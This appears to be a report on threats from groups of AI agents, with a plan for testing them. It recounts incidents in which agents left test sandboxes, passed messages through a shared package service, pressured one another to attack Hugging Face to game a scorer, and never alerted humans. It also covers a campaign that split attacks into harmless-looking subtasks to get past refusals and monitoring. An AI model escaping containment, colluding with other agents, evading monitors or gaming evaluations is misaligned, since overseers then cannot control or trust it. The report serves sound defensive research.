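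Anthropic considers the group and the independent agents comparably efficient at finding flaws in the core code. The group used about 200,000 tokens for each flaw there, and the independent agents used roughly 310,000. This difference may be chance, because the independent agents made only 21 findings. Counting all its findings, the group used roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw, but around half of those flaws were outside the core code, and the independent agents were confined to that code.

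The group's main advantage was therefore its freedom to choose where to look, which a single agent could also be given. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so a defender has a reason to use both. Anthropic predicts that specialised, coordinated groups will eventually do better than independent agents, but this experiment doesn't show that they already do.

Groups did worse when the agents depended on one another's work. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. All the games were bad, and assigning roles or appointing a chief executive agent made little difference. The 80-agent groups running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code, respectively, but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted.

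Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 had both a high completion rate and a lot of shared code. A tester who measured only completed changes would have mistaken agents working separately for agents coordinating better.

### Newer models and mixed groups

Newer models did better on several of these tests, including the lying scout and the conflict over languages, but improvement on one test does not reliably predict improvement on another. Mythos agents usually made peace eventually, but Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly. A company that replaces its model should repeat all the tests, including those the old model passed.

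Most of the groups also consisted of copies of one model, often with nearly identical instructions. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to behave less alike because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. These differences should make identical choices less common, but they may introduce other problems.

In May 2026, the company Emergence AI placed ten agents in each of five simulated worlds for 15 days, according to Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds*. The rules banned theft, violence and deception. Four worlds each used a single model, and the fifth used several. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no recorded violence in their own world, but some Claude agents in the mixed world turned to intimidation and theft. In the world that used only Grok 4.1 Fast, the company counted 183 crimes, and all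 ten agents were dead within four days.

*Emergence World* (2026), the company's paper on the platform, concludes that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. That fits the other evidence, but one world of each type is a very small sample. Without several runs of the all-Claude world, nobody can tell how much of its peacefulness was due to chance. Emergence AI sells systems for managing agents and argues for an additional safety layer, so it has an interest in alarming results.

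Nearly all these scenarios also contain a built-in temptation or conflict, because researchers chose them to provoke failure. Agents may also misbehave during less provocative work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind paper in which some of 100 agents working on maths problems began to cheat and others acted against it. But simulations like these measure how often agents fail once a difficult situation exists, and a company also needs to know how often the situation arises.

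Suppose that conflicting instructions occur in 1 of every 200 jobs in the invoice workflow, and that the agents undo each other's work in 60% of those cases. The agents would then undo each other's work in 0.3% of all jobs. The team can estimate the 60% by simulation with its own agents and prompts, but it has to get the 1 in 200 from its records of what people actually ask the agents to do.

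## Agents in live environments: a red-team study and incident reports

A company's records cover only situations that have already come up. To find others, researchers can connect agents to real email accounts and chat servers and let people interact with the agents freely. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six such agents.

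### Two weeks with six agents

The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, long-term memory, tools and a scheduler. Each agent had its own virtual machine and email account, and could run any command on that machine and edit every file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions. Four agents using the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 shared one chat server, and two using Claude Opus 4.6 shared another. Each agent had an owner who controlled it, but other researchers could also message it.

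The software woke each agent every 30 minutes to look for work, but the agents rarely set themselves tasks and usually asked people for detailed instructions. Shapira and colleagues rate the agents' autonomy at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5, because they handled subtasks alone but did not reliably recognise when to hand over to a person. The agents had much broader permissions than that rating suggests.

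In one case, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a fictional password secret and later to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it offered to reset the whole email account. The researcher approved this twice, and the agent lost access to its mail without properly checking that the secret was gone. This failure arises because the agent serves one person while taking requests from another, so a component test with a single user would miss it.

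Some failures occurred without a hostile request. According to the later web edition of *Agents of Chaos*, an agent told to check email and reply when appropriate answered the same messages repeatedly, because nobody had specified when it should stop. Its owner needed several days of revisions to fix this.

Several cases involved more than one agent. Agents collaborated and shared knowledge, but they also picked up unsafe practices from one another and passed on libellous claims within their community. Useful and harmful exchanges used the same links, so an owner who cut the links to stop unsafe practices from spreading would also have lost the useful exchanges.

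The agents also behaved safely in some cases. They refused to help forge the sender of an email, rejected a social engineering attempt, and did not tamper with data by editing files directly when they were supposed to use an interface. When someone broadcast a malicious instruction, the agents identified it as a policy violation. When someone asked to browse their configuration files, they coordinated with each other about the suspicious request, which shows that communication between agents can protect a group as well as endanger it.

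Shapira and colleagues report at least ten significant security breaches, but they aimed to show that serious failures exist, not to estimate how often they happen. One breach is enough to refute a claim that agents like these cannot leak data to a stranger, but it doesn't show whether the attack would work once in two attempts or once in two hundred. The refusals don't establish a rate either, since an agent that rejects one manipulative message may accept the next. Readers also can't use the cases to compare the two models, because the models ran on different servers with different owners.

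The study also departed from OpenClaw's security advice by giving untrusted people direct access to agents' chat channels. This was unsafe, and a critic could reasonably call it a misuse of the software, but people do expose agents to strangers. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks.

*Agents of Chaos* uses words such as "believed" only as shorthand for what the agents did and wrote. The same caution applies to the much larger incident at OpenAI, where most of the evidence about motives comes from the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts.

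### A package service that connected isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal security test broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists the risks that its controls addressed: uncontrolled outbound network activity, connections to prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into which model had done what on the network. All three concern an agent's dealings with the outside world, and the list does not mention interactions between agents.

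The agents all needed software packages. OpenAI didn't want them to download these from the internet, so it provided an internal package service, a copy of Artifactory, with a credential that the agents shared. This was a sensible way to reduce outside access, but it also created shared state.

Two outside organisations, the AI model evaluator METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, later examined the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that Artifactory is not explicitly designed to isolate its users from one another. In July, an agent could leave messages there using only the permissions it needed to install packages.

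The service was in the same position as the notes file in the invoice workflow, except that nobody had intended it to hold notes. The shared credential probably also made actions harder to attribute, because a shared account doesn't identify which agent acted.

### Missed signals from May to July

The message board began during training. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to get to the internet through the package service. The attempt failed but left a file on the service. On 12 May, an agent with a similar problem wrote a note asking any other agent to upload a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own.

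The agents did this with the credential that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a vulnerability, so a scan for software flaws would have found nothing wrong with the notes.

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the service, partly by using information from the board. OpenAI's account then includes three occasions when its staff saw part of the problem.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
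|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report mentions no response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After heavy agent activity made the service fail, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the weaknesses it knew about |

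Security tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI had closed the routes it had identified, but on 8 July agents found another way to leave notes for other agents, in folder names. Some of the new agents ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use, so emptying the service may not have removed the habit of looking for a board.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not recognise the significance of the message board in early July. A threat model with the entry "agents in separate runs exchange information through a shared service" might have changed that. With that entry, the team that saw the board in May would have known whom to tell, and the on-call staff in June could have had a rule for stopping the run. This is easier to see in hindsight, but OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

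How staff classified the problem probably mattered too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page it has kept updating, says the company first saw even the break-in at Hugging Face mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Someone who sees only a security issue will look for a flaw to patch, and may not ask why the agents were searching for flaws or whether they will do it again.

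OpenAI has since begun writing escalation rules that name unauthorised coordination between agents or runs as a trigger. The company now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. That rule would probably have stopped the run in June. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

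The threat model also needs to cover the monitoring system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

### How 1,200 agents came to cooperate

The tests that began after the rebuild involved tens of thousands of agents. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Within a few hours of the start, the board had over 50 agents and more than 1,000 messages. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a highly persistent research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

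According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Most of the agents that looked for help seem to have had tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's own evaluations. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If those figures count each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

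Only a small minority of agents ever used the board. That was enough, because one agent's rare discovery could spread to the rest.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the answers that ExploitGym required. But they had read the paper describing the test and wrongly concluded that OpenAI was using an automated scorer that also checked how they had obtained the answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how that scorer worked.

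Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), which relays an article in Fortune, reports a later analysis of the scoring by Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors. They found that an agent that could not solve its task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. Knox considers this one probable cause of the behaviour, among others. A component test could examine this incentive by giving one agent an impossible task and observing whether it admits defeat.

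### Group behaviours and earlier warnings

Impossible tasks and poor incentives could make a single agent cheat, but other behaviours depended on the group. The table compares the main ones with the nearest ideas in the lists available before the incident.

| Behaviour | What happened in July | Nearest earlier idea |
|---|---|---|
| Shared discoveries | An agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others | Network effects, in Hammond and colleagues' list |
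| Assigned roles | One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted them often delegated further | Delegation and misplaced trust between agents, in OWASP's list |
| Runs risked for the group | Agents carried out experiments that could ruin their own results so that others could learn from them | Emergent agency, in Hammond and colleagues' list, but only loosely |
| Peers cited as justification | Agents continued with an attack they had recognised as out of scope because others were taking part | Conformity bias, in the Gradient Institute's 2025 list |

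Sharing had the most visible effect. On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and another confirmed it on the board. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join in, and over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period soon took part.

The coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that could be traced back to it. It had taken over from an earlier agent with the same task, which passed on its notes because the new agent had more of its computing budget left. The knowledge in those notes was therefore still available after the earlier agent's run ended.

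The table includes agents risking their own runs for the group. Some agents acted as recruiters, looking for others whose budgets had nearly run out and pressing them to try something dangerous. One agent volunteered for an experiment that might permanently crash its environment. It never reported back, and the others then warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. The group persuaded another agent, which still had a very large budget, to end its run early to gain information for them. Some agents thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and recruiters argued that they therefore had little to lose.

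Peer influence appears in the agents' reasoning text. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure exceeded its task, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But when Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, these classifiers detected a wish to help peers in only 21. They detected an interest in the scorer in 97 and direct assignment in 25.

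The group occasionally restrained its members. One agent had access to someone else's email account and asked the board whether to email a researcher for data. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. However, in about 1,300 transcripts the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering whether to alert a person, and none of those agents alerted anyone. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. OpenAI's accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), has a section on difficult tasks "without a safe exit". A button for reporting a broken task would be a simple remedy, though a team would have to test whether agents use it.

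Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, writes that all of the recent incidents were anticipated. He points to Hammond and colleagues' warning that groups could develop dangerous capabilities that no member has, and to Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' warning about rogue swarms. The incidents were anticipated in general terms, but neither warning would have led anyone to inspect the folder names in a package service.

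A more specific analysis could have anticipated more. The clearest omissions were the channel and the sharing of discoveries, because a map of shared resources, like the one for the invoice workflow, would have included the package service. The roles were also foreseeable, because OpenAI trains its models to delegate. An analyst who knew about conformity bias could have asked what agents would do after seeing others cheat. Few would have predicted that agents would give up their own runs for strangers, although a system test with shared state and impossible tasks might have revealed it.

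It is unclear how much the group changed its members' behaviour. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents that found it might have misbehaved anyway. We can't tell from the participation rate of over 90%, because it covers only agents that had found the board. It would help to compare them with agents that had equally hopeless tasks but never found it, but Wijk and colleagues analysed only participants.

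### Whether communication is the problem

OpenAI says that communication between agents can create risk but is not inherently a problem. The company trains its models to use an official collaboration tool that lets an agent start a few helpers and exchange information with them. It argues that the message board situation differed from this training because agents with unrelated tasks were cooperating through a channel nobody had provided.

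The distinction is reasonable because a company can log an official channel, limit who uses it and switch it off. Banning all communication would also rule out most of the useful work that groups of agents do.

But OpenAI's own findings suggest that the official tool helped cause the unofficial behaviour. OpenAI believes that agents learned from the tool that working with other agents is useful, then tried to do so where the tool was unavailable. In some training runs, an agent left notes in shared infrastructure as a memory aid or while testing something, and other agents inferred from the notes that other agents were present. A threat model should therefore record whether a model was trained to collaborate, even if the planned system gives its agents no way to do so.

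OpenAI also reviewed one training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with agents that should not have had it, rose sharply. A monitor that only counted unauthorised messages would have missed this increase.

### Limits of the evidence

OpenAI had switched safeguards off so the test could measure the most its models could do. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous security work, the standing instructions that customers' agents receive, or the automatic review of risky actions. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its normal ChatGPT setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym.

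That figure comes from the company itself. If it is right, the July numbers are a poor guide to what customers' agents will do, though even a hundredfold reduction per agent may leave some risk when tens of thousands are running. The incident is more directly relevant to test environments, which need their own threat models because they may have the weakest safeguards and the most capable models.

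The independent investigation was also limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The events in May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems, the quality of its safeguards and its plans for repair were outside their scope. The account of the missed signals therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say that, apart from the removals marked in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

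The investigators estimate that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

A bigger weakness is that AI agents did much of the analysis. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. It produced well over a thousand pages of findings, which they could only spot-check. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. It was also one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Counts of messages and agents are probably more reliable than the model's judgements about motives, which include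 the figure of 97 agents out of 100.

### Agents that met across test runs

A smaller incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in the same month. AISI (2026) reports that its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July, during a routine security test. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute had run the test 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

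Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its security classifiers off, for the other two, according to a breakdown quoted in Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026).

According to Anderson, copies of Mythos 5 coordinated with agents in other runs through public code repositories and used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. The unintended channel at OpenAI was inside the company, but this one was a public website, which a team would overlook if it mapped only its own infrastructure.

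Agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. *Agents of Chaos* doesn't provide a rate like this. But if some agents built on what others had left behind, the runs were not independent, and 8% could be too high or too low for an agent that starts with a clean environment. The split between models is also hard to interpret without the number of runs for each model.

Financiarul, again citing Fortune, reports more than 100 incidents in which agents from major laboratories left their test environments and attacked outside organisations. The count shows that such incidents are no longer isolated, but not what share of tests led to one, because we don't know how many tests ended without incident.

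### An espionage campaign divided among agents

The agents at OpenAI and AISI acted without instructions to attack anyone outside the test, but people directed the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude in that campaign. According to Anderson, the group had Claude break the work into subtasks that looked harmless and then had other Claude agents carry them out.

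The campaign got past both the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring, so it is a real case of the weakness that Makins and colleagues demonstrated in their experiments. It also gives threat modellers a different question to ask about the links between agents, namely what information is missing from them. At OpenAI, the danger came from information passing between agents that should have been separate, whereas GTG-1002 benefited because the agents and monitors did not see the whole plan.

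Stricter classifiers can block whole subjects, such as advanced security work, even when a request looks harmless. Anderson warns that the same method can still be used in subjects that developers don't block. Stricter classifiers also don't help with open-weight models, which rely on refusals alone.

### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

Anderson's more speculative lesson from these incidents is that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to need help, so it has more reason to recruit. Within a group, ambitious goals may spread because agents that hold them seek more influence. And if companies keep shutting such groups down, the most persistent groups will survive.

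The incident at OpenAI fits the first step, because agents mainly sought help when they were stuck, but it gives little support to the second. Anderson acknowledges that the group stayed focused on passing its test even after gaining extensive access to another company's systems.

His evidence for persistence is that OpenAI cleared the original message board without detecting it and the agents later built another. However, according to OpenAI's report, published on the same day as his article, responders had identified the board on 27 June, although the people in charge did not learn how significant it was. The agents may also have built another board because training had taught the model to look for one, an explanation that doesn't require any competition between groups.

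Anderson's point about correlated failures has better support. Safety arguments often rest on evidence that a model has no hidden goal it pursues everywhere, but the agents at OpenAI apparently didn't need such a goal to misbehave together. Many copies of a model faced the same kind of impossible task in the same environment, and hundreds ended up misbehaving.

He adds that developers' published safety tests barely cover groups of agents. By his account, the only exceptions are some basic tests of group capabilities for Claude Opus 5 and a simulated business competition called Vending-Bench Arena. The competition also shows a risk in teaching agents to resist one another. A Claude model that Anthropic had trained to withstand hostile agents and run businesses lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused refunds. This behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out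 of Claude Opus 4.8. A developer that trains its agents to ignore a rogue message board should therefore also test how they treat honest colleagues and customers.

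## From threat model to test plan: measuring what red-teaming leaves out

A team with a good threat model still has to decide which tests to run and when to stop. The number of attacks tried is the easiest figure to report, and automation can now make it very large.

### 674 attacks in three hours

Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, describe an agent that plans and runs red-team attacks from a plain-language request. All three work for Dreadnode, the security company that makes the agent. In their demonstration, the agent made 674 attacks in about three hours on Llama Scout, a language model that Meta released in April 2025. They report a success rate of 85%.

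The agent combined 68 harmful goals with three methods of attack and five ways of presenting the request, which gives 1,020 combinations. Its 674 attacks covered at most 66% of them. More importantly, every attack was a conversation with one model. The tool's catalogue includes attacks on the trust between agents, but this demonstration didn't use them. If the invoice team ran the same attacks on the model behind its intake agent, it would be testing that one component but not the links between agents.

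The success rate also overstates how often the model complied. It counts 573 "findings", but the model complied fully with only 401 attacks and partly with another 20, so at least 152 findings must come from attacks it refused. Without them, the rate is 62%.

The number of attacks a red-teaming agent runs doesn't measure coverage, because some gaps don't show up in the count. Dheekonda told Help Net Security (*AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*) that the agent sometimes refuses to build a legitimate test because its own model classifies the goal as harmful. He also said that skilled people still do better than the agent on new exploit chains and on targets with little history of attacks, which describes most multi-agent systems. The agent is still useful for testing a component thoroughly and often.

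### Nine tests for four agents

A better measure starts from the conditions the tests should include. Suppose each agent in the invoice workflow can be normal, mistaken or hostile. A mistaken agent misreads something and passes the error on in good faith, while a hostile one tries to send money to the wrong account. The tester creates these conditions by changing an agent's instructions or scripting its output. With four agents, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations.

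The obvious short plan changes one agent at a time. It has one test in which every agent is normal, four with one mistaken agent and four with one hostile agent. The team can measure what these nine tests leave out by counting combinations of conditions for each pair of agents. Each pair has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, and four agents form six pairs, which makes 54 combinations in total. The plan covers 30 of them and misses the 24 in which both agents are mistaken or hostile.

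Combinatorial testing is a way to choose tests that cover more of these pairs. It uses a covering array, which NIST (2016) defines as a matrix containing every combination of values for any t factors, where the tester chooses t. The following array has t = 2 and also needs only nine tests. Statisticians call it an orthogonal array because each pair appears equally often, here exactly once.

| Test | Intake | Records | Payments | Reviewer |
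|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| 2 | Normal | Mistaken | Mistaken | Mistaken |
| 3 | Normal | Hostile | Hostile | Hostile |
| 4 | Mistaken | Normal | Mistaken | Hostile |
| 5 | Mistaken | Mistaken | Hostile | Normal |
| 6 | Mistaken | Hostile | Normal | Mistaken |
| 7 | Hostile | Normal | Hostile | Mistaken |
| 8 | Hostile | Mistaken | Normal | Hostile |
| 9 | Hostile | Hostile | Mistaken | Normal |

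In any two columns, the nine rows contain nine different pairs, so the array covers all 54 pairs. It covers only 36 of the 108 triples. There are four ways to choose three agents, with 27 combinations for each choice, and each of the nine tests covers four triples.

Every test except test 1 has exactly three faulty agents, a weakness that the pair count doesn't show. No test covers the impostor's fraud, in which only the intake agent malfunctions. Test 4 pairs a mistaken intake agent with a normal records agent, but its reviewer agent is hostile, so a wrong payment wouldn't show whether a careful reviewer would have stopped it. Having three faulty agents also makes it hard to tell which one caused the harm.

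The team should therefore run both sets. They share the test in which every agent is normal, so together they need 17 tests.

| Plan | Tests | Pairs covered | Triples covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 9 | 30 of 54 | 28 of 108 |
| Orthogonal array | 9 | 54 of 54 | 36 of 108 |
| Both | 17 | 54 of 54 | 60 of 108 |
| Every combination | 81 | 54 of 54 | 108 of 108 |

The reduction in tests grows with the number of factors. The five circumstances listed earlier for the invoice workflow, such as the sender and the state of the notes file, had 144 combinations. They form 77 pairs of values, and 12 well-chosen tests cover them all. An impostor and a false note would then appear together in at least one test. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) explains the method in more detail and introduces free software that generates the arrays.

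Studies of real software faults support testing pairs. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two factors caused most of the failures its researchers examined, with progressively fewer caused by three or more. NIST said in 2016 that no known failure had involved more than six. NIST also warns that testing pairs alone is not enough, and recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance. In the invoice example, 27 tests could cover every triple.

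How well this evidence applies to agents is uncertain. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing neural networks, points out that combinatorial testing assumes most failures involve few factors. NIST's evidence comes from conventional software, where a fault might appear whenever the altitude is zero and the volume is below 2.2, and a test either meets those conditions or doesn't. "Hostile", however, covers countless behaviours, and a single test tries only one.

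The guarantee also depends on the factors the team chose, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) notes for models that answer questions about images. If the notes file isn't a factor, the tests can cover all of the agents' conditions without showing how the agents handle old notes. The same paper cites evidence that tests can cover more of a neural network's internal activity without finding more defects. A team can check its own plan by planting faults, such as an outdated copy of the supplier records given to the reviewer agent, and counting how many the tests detect.

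### Permitted links and forbidden actions

The workflow's design also provides a list of things to test. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) represents a workflow as a graph of agents, tools and delegation paths. Its tests should exercise every agent, permitted tool and delegation path, and show that each restriction works.

A log without forbidden actions does not show that a restriction was tested. Kahani and Bagherzadeh require a test that prompts the agent to break the restriction and records the result. In one airline workflow, for example, an agent may only route enquiries, so a customer in the test would ask it to change a seat itself. The restriction counts as tested only if the log shows a refusal, a block, a redirection or an attempt to change the seat.

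They tried this on ten workflows with 49 agents and 47 tools, using a language model to write the test scenarios. Even tests written for this purpose exercised only 54 of 75 permitted links between agents and tools (72%) and 36 of 48 delegation paths (75%). Attempts to provoke forbidden tool calls succeeded for 23 of 248 restrictions (9%).

The limits in the invoice workflow include eight actions that particular agents must not take, such as the payments agent editing supplier records. Each action needs its own test that gives the agent a reason to take it. The graph would treat each agent's access to the notes file as a separate link, so the tests could cover all four links without any agent reading what another had written. The team therefore also has to test that every agent reads and acts on a note from each of the others, which adds 12 items to the list.

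Kahani and Bagherzadeh say that even full coverage of this kind doesn't guarantee safe or correct behaviour. But a link that no test has exercised is a definite gap, and a team can easily find it by checking the logs of tests it has already run.

### How many times to repeat a test

Agents vary between runs, so the team has to repeat each test. With a true failure rate of p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n, as before. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about

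3 / n

After 60 clean runs, the bound is about 5%, and after 300 it is about 1%. With few runs, the exact bound is slightly lower than the formula gives, such as 14% instead of 15% after 20 clean runs. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 / n.

Suppose the invoice team runs each of its 17 tests 20 times and sees no failures in 340 runs. It could report an upper bound of 0.9% on the failure rate, but that bound applies to an average that treats all 17 conditions as equally common, and in real use all four agents are probably normal most of the time. For any one condition, such as a hostile records agent with three normal colleagues, the bound is still 14%. Reporting only the 0.9% figure would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

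The count also has to start again after a fix, because the earlier runs tested a different system.

### Estimating unseen types of failure

The 3/n bound applies to a failure the team knows how to recognise. The Good-Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how often new types of failure will appear.

Suppose the team makes 200 runs of the invoice workflow under varied conditions and sorts the failures by type. Five types, such as duplicate payments and invoices that stall between two agents, appear repeatedly. Another six types appear once each. The estimated chance that the next run will show a new type is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs:

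6 / 200 = 3%

This works because one of the 200 runs, picked at random, can stand in for the next run. It shows a failure type absent from the other 199 only if it is one of the six runs with a unique failure, a chance of 6 in 200. If the team makes another 100 runs under the same conditions, it should expect about three new types.

The estimate helps the team decide whether to keep testing. If all 11 types had appeared several times, more of the same tests would probably find little. Because six appeared only once, the team has good reason to continue. But six is a small number, and the true rate could easily be half or double the estimate. The estimate also depends on how analysts sort the failures. If they classed those six failures as one type, it would drop to zero although the system hadn't changed. Nor does it predict severity, so the next new type could be a misspelt note or the loss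 of a month's payments.

### Why the estimates can be too low

Both calculations assume that future runs will resemble the tests and that one run doesn't affect another. An attacker has good reason to break the first assumption. If one of the 81 combinations always leads to theft and the other 80 never do, tests chosen at random will show a failure rate of 1.2%, but an attacker who finds that combination and can produce it will succeed every time. Attackers also break the second assumption, because they learn from failed attempts.

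Companies break the same assumption when they change models. *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on retesting agents after changes, notes that an agent can behave very differently on another model. It proposes measuring model coverage, the share of intended models that a team has tested, and combining it with four other kinds of coverage in a geometric mean. A geometric mean is stricter than an ordinary average, but it can still make testing look more complete than it is. A team that tests one of four models and scores 100% on everything else gets a combined score of 76%. It is better to report the 25% model coverage separately.

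Agents that recognise tests are harder to deal with, because the team may not know its results are misleading. Speeki's *Measuring agentic AI risk*, a vendor's summary of guidance from UC Berkeley, mentions research in which advanced models behaved differently when they recognised an evaluation. In the invoice workflow, a supplier called "Test Company 7" or a bank with no other customers could reveal the test. The team can run the same cases with and without such clues. If the agents behave better when the clues are present, passing results deserve less trust. If there is no difference, the agents may still have noticed something that both versions share.

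The runs may also affect one another, as they did when agents in AISI's tests found material left by earlier runs. If the notes file isn't reset, one bad note can cause 20 failures, or one good note can prevent them. Tests of long-term behaviour need the notes to build up, so the team should count each simulated month as one run, however many invoices it contains.

These problems mostly make the estimate lower than the real risk. The calculations are still worth doing, because even under ideal assumptions, 20 clean runs are too few to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

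### Testing the whole system

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI red-teaming concentrates too much on flaws in models. It proposes testing both the model and the whole system throughout its life, including its data, its users and the organisation around it. Findings from each should change what the team tests in the other. For systems with several agents, it recommends mapping the feedback loops between agents, people and the environment, and building a threat model of behaviour that appears only when these interact.

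Majumdar and colleagues make recommendations but do not test them in an experiment, and they accept that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer fully to AI. Their advice is also too general to use as a test plan. The table shows how the invoice team could turn one entry in its threat model into a system test.

| Part of the plan | False-note test |
|---|---|
| Threat | A false note leads the records agent to replace an account number, and the reviewer agent approves a payment to the new account |
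| Agents | All four, with the prompts, models, tools and permissions they have in daily use |
| Starting state | A copy of the six-month-old notes file and supplier database, with invented account numbers |
| Change | A forged request with a false confirmation attached; for comparison, the same request without the attachment |
| Length | Until the supplier's next invoice is paid, then another simulated month |
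| Harm | Money reaches the wrong account in a simulated bank; false notes that remain in the file count separately |
| Evidence | Every message, note, database change and approval, with the name of the agent responsible |
| Stop rule | Any attempt to connect to a system outside the test |
| Repetitions | 60 for each version |

Real prompts and permissions matter because small simplifications can remove the failure. If the tester gives the records agent read-only access for safety, the fraud can't happen, and the test passes only because of that restriction. The extra month lets the team see whether agents later cite the false note as evidence.

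The plan should also include partial failures, because a workflow that keeps running with one check missing is often harder to notice than a complete breakdown. Majumdar and colleagues recommend checking that a system keeps some of its functions when a part fails. For payments, the team also has to check that the part that keeps working is safe. It could switch off the reviewer agent halfway through a batch and see whether payments wait or go out unchecked. It could also make the database return half a record, or restart one agent with an empty memory while the other three continue.

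Companies often upgrade one agent at a time, so combinations of old and new models need their own tests. If each of the four agents could run on an old or a new model, there are 16 combinations, but five tests can cover every pairing of versions between any two agents. These tests would show, for instance, whether the old reviewer model still interprets the new payments model's descriptions correctly.

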